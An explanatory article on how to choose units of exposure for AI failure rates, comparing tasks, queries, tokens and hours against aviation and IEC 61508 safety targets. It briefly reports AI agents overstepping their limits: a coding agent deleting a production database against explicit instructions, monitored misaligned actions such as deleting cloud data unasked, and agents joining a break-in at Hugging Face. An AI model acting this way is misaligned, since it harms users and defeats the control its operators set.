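# Choosing units of exposure for AI failure rates: queries, tasks, tokens or hours

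## What a failure rate measures

A failure rate is the number of failures expected from a system divided by the amount of use that produces them. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, reliability theory developed as a tool that nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used to set profitable premiums. Engineers later applied it to aircraft, power stations and telephone exchanges, where they usually measure use in hours of operation or in the number of times the equipment has to act.

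The denominator of a failure rate is harder to choose for systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A company can count the pieces of text the system writes, the requests it answers, the jobs it finishes, the hours it runs or the people who use it. Each measures use, but each gives a different failure rate for the same failures. Anyone who wants to hold an AI system to an engineering standard therefore has to pick a unit and convert the standard into it.

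### Failures and exposure

A failure is an event, defined in advance, in which the system does something it must not do or omits something it must do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions forbidding such changes. A support agent would fail by omission if it never passed on a customer's report of a gas leak.

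NIST lets the reliability engineer and the customer decide what counts as a failure, and AI developers have the same freedom. Developers most often publish the share of test tasks that a system completes correctly, which is a poor substitute for a failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues object that this measure treats a formatting error and a deleted file as equivalent failures. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks might do serious harm in one task in a hundred or one in a million.

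Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could occur, and the unit of exposure is whatever one counts that use in. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, explain that failures are divided by exposure because software that nobody executes never fails. They preferred to measure exposure in processor time. For large systems where processor time was hard to measure directly, they suggested counting commands or transactions and multiplying by the average time each one took. Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, allow failures per "natural" unit, such as pages of output, telephone calls, jobs or queries, without converting to time. Which natural unit makes sense depends on who wants the failure rate. The Shape of Code's *the units of measurement for software reliability* (2024) suggests documents written for the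 user of a word processor, and millions of lines translated for the user of a compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run.

The term "failure rate" has two meanings. NIST uses it for the rate at which surviving items are failing at a particular instant, and compares it to a speedometer reading. This rate is also called the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next moment or step, given no failure so far. The other meaning is failures divided by exposure, which is more like the average speed over a whole journey. The two rates agree only if the hazard stays constant.

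### The units of AI use

The token is the smallest unit in common use. It is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as one item. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of an English word. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and those tokens also count as output.

A query is one request to a model and the model's response. A conversation is a series of queries that share a context, so the model receives the earlier exchanges along with each new request. An AI agent is a system in which a model works through a job in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a payment system. The agent's software starts a new query to the model after most steps. An agent task is one job given to an agent, from assignment to completion or abandonment.

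One task can therefore contain many queries. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) analysed Microsoft's operating records and found 9.38 model calls per user request in Deep Research, an agent that searches company material, compared with 2.49 in an ordinary workplace chat. In Deep Research, the software issued 89% of the calls without new input from a person. On the test tasks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), most combinations of model and settings averaged between 12 and 62 turns of the agent's loop per task.

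Hours can be measured in two ways. A wall-clock hour is an hour of real time in which one copy of the system runs, so a hundred copies running at the same time accumulate a hundred wall-clock hours every hour. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work that would take a skilled person an hour, regardless of how long the system takes.

The last unit, the demand, comes from safety engineering. A demand is an occasion when a function is needed and could fail dangerously. A smoke alarm faces a demand when there is smoke, so years without smoke add no demands. Engineers describe such equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails on a single demand. An AI system's demands might be the requests it should refuse, or the moments when it should hand over to a person.

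### The mix of inputs

Every failure rate belongs to a particular pattern of use. The operational profile is the mix of inputs a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build it into their definition of the failure probability for an image classifier. Where the possible inputs are separate items that one could list, the definition reads:

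p = Σ Op(x) · I(x)

Here Op(x) is the probability that x is the next input, I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and the sum runs over all possible inputs. A language model may answer the same input well one time and badly another, so its I(x) must instead be the fraction of times x leads to a failure.

The formula implies that an agent's failure rate can change when its mix of tasks changes, even if the agent itself stays the same. Suppose an agent fails seriously in one refund request out of 5,000 and never in any other kind of task. If refunds make up 10% of its work, its failure rate is one in 50,000 tasks. If refunds rise to 20%, the rate doubles to one in 25,000. Musa and Ackerman therefore tell testers to draw test cases in proportion to the frequencies in the operational profile.

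### Targets and estimates

A failure rate can be a target that somebody requires or an estimate that somebody infers from observation. Both come in the same units, so a reader has to find out which one a figure like "one failure in 50,000 tasks" is before using it.

Musa and Williams set a failure target for an invented call-forwarding service. The designers allow 200 failures per million calls for the whole service. The telephone network accounts for 95 of these, the operating system for 4 and the hardware for 1, which leaves a target of 100 failures per million calls for software that nobody has written or measured yet.

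Musa and Ackerman compare a target failure rate with an estimated one. In their example, a system has failed 98 times in 11.03 hours of processor time, while engineers repaired the faults they found. The team chose a release target of 0.05 failures per hour. The statistical model puts the current rate, after the repairs, at about 0.85 per hour, with 95% confidence that it is no higher than 1.47. The estimate is about 17 times the target, so testing continues.

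### A running example

In this invented example, a company runs a customer-service agent that handles 200,000 tasks a day. An average task takes 12 queries, 7,200 generated tokens and 6 minutes of running time, and would take a person 45 minutes. One task in 50,000 ends in a serious failure, meaning one that does real harm to the customer.

The size of the task is realistic. Twelve queries is slightly more than Deep Research made per request in the Microsoft records, and is at the bottom of the 12-to-62 range on the test tasks. The 7,200 tokens, including hidden reasoning, average 600 per query, or around 450 English words.

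### Two formulas

Most of the arithmetic of failure rates rests on two formulas. The first is the definition turned round:

expected failures = failure rate × exposure

If a system fails once per 50,000 tasks and handles 200,000 tasks a day, the expected number of failures is four a day. This is a long-run average, so some days will have two failures and others seven.

The second formula gives the chance of at least one failure in n units of exposure, if each unit fails with probability p and the units are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely:

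chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each unit fails independently with probability p, the chances of passing multiply, so all n units pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. It succeeds three times in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%, so the chance of at least one failure in three attempts is about 58%.

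People often replace the second formula with the simple product np. That works while np is small compared with 1, because np overstates the true chance by a fraction of roughly np/2. The customer-service agent, with p = 1/50,000 per task, shows where it stops working:

| Tasks (n) | np | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0198 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.181 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.632 |
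| 200,000 | 4 | 0.982 |

Up to a few thousand tasks, the difference between np and the probability of at least one serious failure is too small to matter. At 50,000 tasks np is 1, which would make a serious failure certain, but the agent has a better than one-in-three chance of avoiding one. At 200,000 tasks np is 4, which cannot be a probability. It is still the expected number of failures, as given by the first formula.

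Unlike the formula for expected failures, the formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that units fail independently, and it can be far off when they don't. Suppose the agent's failures all come from a software fault that strikes 40 customers at once, on one day in ten. The average is still four failures a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 10%, not the 98% that the second formula gives.

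### One record in six units

Dividing the same failures by each measure of use gives the agent's record in every unit:

| Unit of exposure | Amount per task | Amount per day | Failure rate per unit | One failure in every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent task | 1 | 200,000 | 2×10⁻⁵ | 50,000 tasks |
| Query | 12 | 2.4 million | 1.7×10⁻⁶ | 600,000 queries |
| Token | 7,200 | 1.44 billion | 2.8×10⁻⁹ | 360 million tokens |
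| Wall-clock hour | 0.1 | 20,000 | 2×10⁻⁴ | 5,000 hours |
| Human-equivalent hour | 0.75 | 150,000 | 2.7×10⁻⁵ | 37,500 hours |
| Day of service | – | 1 | 4 | 6 hours |

The rows are averages over all the agent's work, so they can be correct even if some tokens or minutes are more dangerous than others. They are also consistent with one another. One copy of the agent, running without a break, would average 5,000 hours, or about seven months, between serious failures. But the company's 20,000 wall-clock hours a day mean that about 830 copies are running at any moment on average, and together they run for 5,000 hours every six hours.

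A reader who overlooked the unit would think the customer-service agent's per-token failure rate, 2.8×10⁻⁹, was close to the target for systems whose failure would kill hundreds of people. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration works to a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and 2.8×10⁻⁹ is within a factor of three of that number. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a table of John Musa's that matches targets to consequences: 10⁻⁹ failures per hour where a failure would kill hundreds of people, 10⁻⁶ where it would kill one or two, and 10⁻³ where it would cost $1,000.

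The aviation figure is per hour, however, and the agent writes 72,000 tokens in each hour of running time, so its failure rate is 2×10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 200,000 times the aviation figure, and in Musa's table it falls between the targets for a $1,000 loss and for one or two deaths. Four customers a day are seriously harmed, whichever unit the company uses to report the rate.

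## What engineering targets mean by "per hour" and "per demand"

The aviation limit that the customer-service agent missed by a factor of 200,000 is one failure per billion flight hours, averaged over whole flights. It applies to each separate way an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe, rather than to the aircraft as a whole. Makers of industrial safety equipment work to other targets, some of which are set per demand instead of per hour. Before borrowing one of these targets for an AI system, a developer has to know which failures it counts and what unit of exposure it divides them by.

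### Where 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from

An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice to makers of large airliners, traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that around 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

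That total is hard to check. European regulators, who followed the same reasoning in *AMJ 25.1309*, remarked that nobody can say whether an aircraft meets it before considering all the systems on board. The British regulators also found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. They assumed instead that an airliner has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

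10⁻⁷ per flight hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that affects safety, such as the loss of all electrical power, whatever failures cause it. It often takes several failures at once. In one of the FAA's examples, a part is allowed to fail as often as once in a million flight hours because a catastrophe also requires a second, hidden fault that is present no more than a thousandth of the time. The catastrophe's rate is therefore at most 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

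The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each catastrophic failure condition assumes that there are 100 such conditions, a number nobody checked by counting. Anyone who applies the limit to a different machine makes the same assumption. A machine with 10,000 catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit for every one of them and still have a total of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the Concorde figure of 10⁻⁷. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. For an AI agent, the total of 10⁻⁷ is the more sensible figure to use, because nobody has listed the agent's catastrophic failure conditions and the total doesn't depend on how many there are.

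The FAA sets looser limits for less serious failure conditions:

| Severity | Typical effect on people | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

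These limits are orders of magnitude. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the agency may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

The figures are aids for judging a design, and the FAA states that they do not represent its goals or expectations for accident rates. Meeting them is not enough by itself. If experience shows that a catastrophic failure can happen, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable. A design is also unacceptable if any single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The agency treats several failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent.

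An AI agent that could cause a catastrophe with one bad output would break the single-failure rule, however low its failure rate. Having a second copy of the model check the first would probably not help, because both might make the same mistake.

The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers because aircraft designed under its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. Those aircraft had to meet the numbers, satisfy the rule on single failures, and pass engineering review. Their record is therefore good evidence for the whole method, but much weaker evidence that meeting 10⁻⁹ alone makes a machine safe.

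### Averaging over a flight

The FAA calls its unit the "average probability per flight hour" and defines it over the whole life of an aircraft type:

average probability per flight hour = predicted occurrences on all aircraft of the type ÷ total operating hours of those aircraft

Flight hours add up across aircraft, just as wall-clock hours add up across copies of an AI system. If a fleet flies ten million hours a year and its systems exactly meet the total of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, they will cause an average of one severe accident a year.

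Manufacturers calculate the figure from a typical flight. They first estimate how long the average flight lasts and how much of it goes to each phase, such as take-off, cruise and landing. They then work out the probability that the failure condition occurs on such a flight. This probability may differ between flights, because a hidden fault can persist until a mechanic finds it, so they take the mean. Finally, they divide the mean by the length of the average flight. A failure condition with a probability of 5×10⁻⁹ on a five-hour flight comes to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

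MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an unsigned commentary on the guidance, explains why the last step is to divide by the length of the flight. The basic measure of risk in transport is deaths per passenger-mile, and flight hours can stand in for miles because large airliners all cruise at about the same speed. The division lets regulators apply one limit to short-haul and long-haul aircraft.

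The average does not show when in the flight the risk occurs. MathPages compares two systems on an aircraft whose flights last ten hours. The first has a constant hazard of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second has a hazard of 2×10⁻⁸ per hour for the first 30 minutes and none afterwards. Both have a 10⁻⁸ probability of failure per flight, which averages to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

On an aircraft with two-hour flights, the first system's rate is still 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but the second's rises to 5×10⁻⁹. The second system's risk arises at each take-off, and this aircraft takes off five times as often for the same number of flight hours.

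### Failures that can happen only at landing

The FAA makes an exception for failure conditions that matter only in certain phases of flight. These should meet the limit in that phase, "rather than allowing the risk to be averaged out" over the whole flight. The limit then applies per flight, and the manufacturer converts the probability per flight to a figure per flight hour by dividing it by one hour, however long the flight lasts.

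Suppose a failure can occur only at landing and has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight. On a ten-hour flight, the ordinary average is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which meets the catastrophic limit. The exception turns it into 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is ten times too high. The manufacturer would have to reduce the probability to about 10⁻⁹ per landing. The length of the flight changes the first calculation and leaves the second alone:

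| Average flight | Averaged over the whole flight | With the FAA's exception |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 hours | 5×10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 hour | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 30 minutes | 2×10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |

The exception is stricter for flights longer than an hour and more lenient for shorter ones.

A second commentary, MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, calls the exception misguided. It argues that the ordinary calculation already includes failures confined to one phase, and that dividing by one hour defeats the aim of treating short and long flights equally. It adds that the exception departs from the European method, and that the FAA did not address the substance of these objections when commenters raised them. The guidance is advisory, so manufacturers can propose another method.

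Both sides can agree on the probability per flight and still disagree about the limit. Averaging the risk allows an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights to be ten times as likely to crash at each landing as one that makes one-hour flights. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit deaths per mile, because the longer flight carries its passengers ten times as far. The exception holds every landing to the same standard, which makes sense if the aim is to make each landing safe.

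AI developers face a similar choice when an agent can do serious harm in only one step of a task, such as sending a payment. If they divide the number of failures by task length, the agent's measured failure rate falls when it spends longer on harmless work.

Elsewhere in the guidance, the FAA chooses the unit to suit the event. It puts the probability of a strong tailwind at take-off or landing at 3×10⁻³ per flight, and that of the most severe gusts designers must allow for at 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. For hidden faults that depend on the number of flights, it tells manufacturers to measure exposure in flights as well.

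### Rare demands and constant use

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for electrical and electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4 (the strictest). Each level has two limits, and which one applies depends on how often people need the safety function.

The certification company Intertek (2026) explains that if a safety function rarely has to act, the limit is an average probability of dangerous failure on demand. If the function has to act often or all the time, the limit is an average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to protect anyone, so a smoke alarm that sounds when there is no smoke has not failed dangerously.

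A glossary from the equipment maker PR electronics defines a function as "high demand" if it is called on more than once a year, and has a separate category, "continuous demand", for functions that never stop acting. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives a manual safety shutdown as an example of an on-demand function and collision avoidance as an example of a continuous one.

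Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the upper limits for all four levels. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives the same values for the levels on demand:

| Level | At most one demand a year: dangerous failures per demand | More frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 10⁻¹ | below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | below 10⁻² | below 10⁻⁶ |
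| SIL 3 | below 10⁻³ | below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | below 10⁻⁴ | below 10⁻⁸ |

Equipment that rarely has to act needs its own measure because it can break long before anybody notices. Suppose an alarm breaks silently once in a million hours on average, and a technician tests it once a year. When a fire starts, the last test was on average half a year ago, or 4,380 hours. The chance that the alarm has broken since then is about 10⁻⁶ × 4,380, or 0.0044, which puts the alarm in SIL 2. With monthly tests, the alarm breaks just as often, but the technician finds the fault sooner. The average time since the last test falls to 365 hours and the chance to about 0.0004, which puts the alarm in SIL 3.

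To compare the two columns, one needs the rate of demands. In Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the automation company tells engineers to work out the required probability of failure on demand from how often demands arise and how often a dangerous event may happen. For rare demands, the relation is:

dangerous events per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand

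If a function at the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand faces one demand a year, it fails dangerously about 1.1×10⁻⁸ times per hour (10⁻⁴ ÷ 8,760 hours). That is almost exactly the hourly limit for SIL 4. At one demand a year, the two columns set nearly the same limit at every level, because a year is close to 10,000 hours.

The choice between the two units matters a great deal when demands are frequent. Suppose a customer-service agent must pass a conversation to a person whenever a customer reports a danger, and 1,000 customers a day do so. If the agent misses one report in 10,000, it misses one every ten days, or about 4.2×10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour across the whole service. That is more than 400 times the limit for SIL 1. To meet the hourly limit for SIL 4, the agent could miss only about one report in four billion. A company that advertised one miss in 10,000 as "SIL 4 performance"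 would be using the per-demand limit where the hourly limit applies.

The rate per hour also depends on which hours are counted. The agent's copies run for a combined 20,000 wall-clock hours a day. Dividing the same missed reports by those hours gives 5×10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the limit for SIL 1, even though just as many customers are in danger.

### Why software gets procedures instead of a probability

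Engineers developed these probabilities mainly for hardware, which wears out and breaks at unpredictable times. Conventional software produces the same output whenever it has the same input and internal state, so a faulty program fails every time the conditions for the fault arise. Kläs and colleagues say this is why safety standards set no target probabilities for software. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) quotes a similar statement from DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures".

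Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but the FAA acknowledges that this may be impossible for a complex one, because nobody can determine all its possible states, or impractical, because it would require too many tests. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by running the software would also take billions of hours. The agency therefore accepts "development assurance", which consists of planned activities for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. These activities must be more rigorous when a malfunction would have worse consequences.

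DO-178C has five levels of rigour, from E to A. To give AI designers a rough sense of scale, Lohn matches level A to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, B to 10⁻⁷, C to 10⁻⁵ and D to 10⁻³. He admits that treating such levels as simply tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice. Level A shows that developers followed the strictest procedures, not that anyone has measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

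Several researchers still think that AI components should have a numerical target. Kläs and colleagues argue that faults are likely to remain in a component that learned from data, and that statistical methods can estimate how often real use will trigger them. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) argue that machine learning is subject to random as well as systematic errors, and that current software standards therefore do not fit it. They think specifications should state an acceptable error rate, as they do for hardware.

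Kläs and colleagues' argument is easier to defend because it works even if the component always gives the same answer to the same input. The randomness then comes from the operational profile, which determines how often an input that causes a failure occurs.

A numerical target for AI is stricter in one way than aviation's treatment of software, since no conventional program has to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by itself. It is more lenient if it replaces aviation's software development procedures, because a test can miss a fault that a design review would catch.

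Many AI agents do work that people used to do, and aviation does not apply these numbers to people. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors, and instead asks whether a crew would recognise a problem and could reasonably be expected to deal with it. Lohn describes how authorities license pilots and nuclear plant operators by requiring minimum education and hours of supervised work. He considered a similar licence for AI promising but a long way off. One difficulty is that a fault in an AI system can affect every copy, whereas the differences between human operators give some protection against all of them making the same mistake.

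### Targets that lose their unit

Papers on AI sometimes quote an engineering target but drop its unit. Goldman and Tsotsos report that road vehicles should fail no more than 10⁻⁸ times per driving hour. In the next paragraph, they argue that an image classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a hypothetical car with an acceptable failure rate of once in 10⁹ images. The unit has changed from hours to images without a conversion.

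If a camera supplies ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, one failure in 10⁹ images is one in about 28,000 hours. That is 3.6×10⁻⁵ per hour, or 3,600 times the limit for road vehicles. The mistake doesn't weaken the paper's main point, that an error rate of around 1% is far too high for safety-critical use, because the hourly limit makes the gap even wider.

The same paper applies aviation's 10⁻⁹ to "each key component" of an aircraft, although the FAA applies it to each catastrophic failure condition. A reader could conclude that an image classifier needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ even if several other safeguards would also have to fail before anyone was harmed.

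Lohn keeps failures per hour as the unit and calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 per image to reach 10⁻³ failures per hour, the loosest of the aviation levels. The required accuracy depends on how often the classifier has to make a decision. Delseny and colleagues note that the same error rate per obstacle gives 60 times as many failures per hour in a city with an obstacle every minute as in countryside with one every hour.

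A missing unit can sometimes be inferred from the test. Kläs and colleagues require a stop-sign detector to have a probability of less than 0.002 of missing a sign without giving a warning, but they do not state the unit. Their proposed test uses 100,000 images that contain stop signs, so the unit must be one image containing a stop sign. A driver would care more about the rate per sign, and a car may take dozens of images as it approaches one. If it takes 30, each with a 0.002 chance of a miss, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 6%, while the chance of missing the sign in all 30 is practically zero. If fog or graffiti spoils every image of the same sign, the chance of missing it in all 30 could be close to 0.002.

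## Deciding what counts as one failure and one unit of use

A detector that misses the same foggy stop sign in 30 images has failed 30 times or once, depending on what counts as a failure. This count is the numerator of the failure rate, so two people who count failures differently will get different rates from the same records, whatever unit of exposure they use. A team therefore needs to first define failure clearly enough for strangers to apply the definition, then set a rule for counting use.

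### Defining the event

The definition can change a result more than tenfold, as McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*. They used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Their conservative definition, which covered only conversations where a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, matched 1,317 conversations (0.21%). Their expansive definition, which covered any conversation that touched on mental health, even in passing, matched 30,394 (4.90%).

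The 95% confidence intervals are narrow (0.20–0.22% and 4.84–4.95%), but they reflect only sampling error, not classifier mistakes. Human reviewers checked 370 conversations and found that the classifier had wrongly flagged about 5% of those on other subjects. At that rate, false alarms alone could produce a figure close to 4.90%.

A conversation about mental health is an occasion on which a chatbot could fail, not a failure in itself. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 13 of the 1,317 conversations and in no others. A company could truthfully report that it fails in 1% of mental health conversations by the conservative definition, in 0.04% by the expansive one, or in 0.002% of all conversations.

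McBain and colleagues recommend reporting separately on crises, clinically framed conversations and broader emotional conversations. This would also help with counting failures, because a chatbot can fail differently in each. It might overlook an emergency in a crisis, or encourage dependence in an ordinary conversation about loneliness.

A definition of failure also needs a severity threshold. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of its models, an automated monitor graded the severity of the model's behaviour in simulated coding tasks from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged behaviour of severity 1 or 2 in 13.62% of tasks, and of severity 3 or higher in 0.063%. The rate of "misaligned behaviour" is therefore more than 200 times higher if the minor cases count. OpenAI describes severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly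 object to, and makes this definition much easier to apply by giving examples, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

Some disagreement remains even among experts. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated the same responses agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. A team can't remove this disagreement, but it can publish its criteria, its decisions on borderline cases and how often its reviewers agreed.

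### Errors, failed units and incidents

A team that has defined failure can still count it in three ways: by error, by failed unit (a unit of use with at least one error), or by incident (a group of failures with the same cause).

OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for four models, both by claim and by response. For o3, 12.7% of factual claims were wrong and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major wrong claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%. So o3 did slightly better by claims and slightly worse by responses. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the reversal could also arise because a response that makes more claims has more chances to include a wrong one. An average o3 response contained 7.7 correct claims, compared with 6.8 for GPT-4o.

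The two measures are also hard to convert into each other. An o3 response contained about 8.8 claims. If each had an independent 12.7% chance of being wrong, about 70% of responses would contain a wrong claim. The reported 22.0% is far lower, partly because it covers only major errors. Wrong claims may also cluster in the same responses.

Whether failures are counted by claim or by response affects how large an improvement looks. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4, it tested the model on prompts where users had reported factual errors. Individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but full responses were 18% less likely to contain an error. A response that goes from three errors to two has fewer false claims but still counts as a failed response.

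The number of incidents can differ even more from the number of failed units. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. This could count as 700 failures or as one. A single ordinary software fault can also cause many failures. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reported that one routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour.

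A company needs to count failed units to know how many customers it let down, and incidents to know how many faults it has to fix. Failed units are the better numerator for a failure rate, because the share of units that fail can be read as a probability. The number of incidents belongs next to the rate, to warn readers of failures that cluster because they share a cause, context or user.

Incidents need boundaries as well. Anthropic's status notice *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) lists three affected products, with an investigation announced at 14:33, a completed fix at 15:16 and a resolution at 15:41. This could count as one incident or three. Its duration was 43 minutes if measured to the fix or 68 if measured to the resolution, plus however long the errors went unnoticed.

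The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has urged AI companies to log misbehaviour by their agents systematically. To make such logs comparable, companies could group failures with the same identified cause into one incident, which starts at the first recorded failure and ends after a fixed period without another.

### Tokens

Computers count tokens automatically, but models differ in their tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one model's tokeniser splits the same text into 20% more tokens than another's, that model will appear to have a 17% lower failure rate per token for identical answers. Counting characters avoids this problem. OpenAI measures the length of GPT-6 Astra's health answers in characters when it adjusts their scores for length.

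Deciding which tokens to include makes a bigger difference. The customer-service agent in the running example generates 7,200 tokens per task. If 4,800 are hidden reasoning, the customer sees only 2,400, and the failure rate per visible token is three times the rate per generated token.

The tokens a model reads can outnumber both, because an agent's software usually resends the earlier exchanges with each query. If the first query contains 2,000 tokens and each later one contains 600 more than the one before, the model reads 63,600 tokens over 12 queries, almost nine times as many as it writes.

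In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten models on 396 agent tasks, with separate limits of 120,000 input tokens per attempt and 2,048 output tokens per step. They also switched off extended reasoning for two models, which changes what an output token from those models represents.

To make a token count reproducible, a developer should name the tokeniser and its version and count all generated tokens, including hidden reasoning but excluding input. Reporting the number of visible characters as well lets readers compare models that use different tokenisers.

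### Queries

Servers log every query, so queries are easy to count, but software sends many of them automatically. Suppose 100 people each send one query, 10 of the queries fail, and the software retries those 10, with one failing again. The log contains 110 queries and 11 failures, a failure rate of 10%, although only one of the 100 people went without an answer.

Agents add other kinds of automatic query. An agent may start sub-agents to handle parts of its job. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands before they run. When a model replied without using a tool, Khanal and colleagues' software sent it up to three corrective messages, formatted as user messages. A count of user messages in those logs would therefore include some that no person wrote.

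A developer can avoid most of this confusion by counting every completed call to the model under test, including retries and calls by sub-agents, but not calls to other models that check its work. The developer should also state how many of the queries came from a person and how many of those ended in failure after all retries.

OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which means about one violation in 2,100 outputs. The estimate leaves out the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expects users to encounter fewer violations. Reports of a failure rate per query should state whether it describes the model alone or the whole product.

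### Conversations

A conversation has no natural end. One person may return to the same thread for months, while another opens a new one for every question. The two may use the chatbot the same amount but have very different numbers of conversations.

OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first, but after many more messages give a response that violates its safety training. Even if the safeguards stayed equally reliable, a longer conversation would have more chances to fail. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with 20 responses has about an 18% chance of including at least one unsafe response.

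Memory makes the boundary even less clear. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a person may show signs of harmful intent in one conversation, then make a related request in another that may look harmless without the context of the first. OpenAI therefore has a model write short safety notes that ChatGPT can use later. If ChatGPT still gives a dangerous answer, the failure should count once, in the conversation that contains the answer, even though it depends on both.

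Developers could treat a conversation as over after 24 hours without a message and count any later message as the start of a new one. The 24-hour cutoff is arbitrary, but anyone with the logs could repeat the count. Developers would also need to publish the typical and longest conversation lengths and say whether memory was on.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates how often chatbots might undermine people's judgement, counted per conversation, from 1.5 million interactions with Anthropic's Claude in December 2025. At the rates found there, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000, or one in 1,300, with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. This figure is for potential harm. Actual harm is much harder to count per conversation, because a user who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never return to the conversation to say so.

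### Tasks

Counting agent tasks requires a rule for when an agent has abandoned one. Khanal and colleagues ended an attempt when the agent declared itself finished or reached a limit on steps. They also stopped agents that used up their input tokens or made the same tool call three times within six steps. With rules like these, every attempt ends and can be counted in the denominator.

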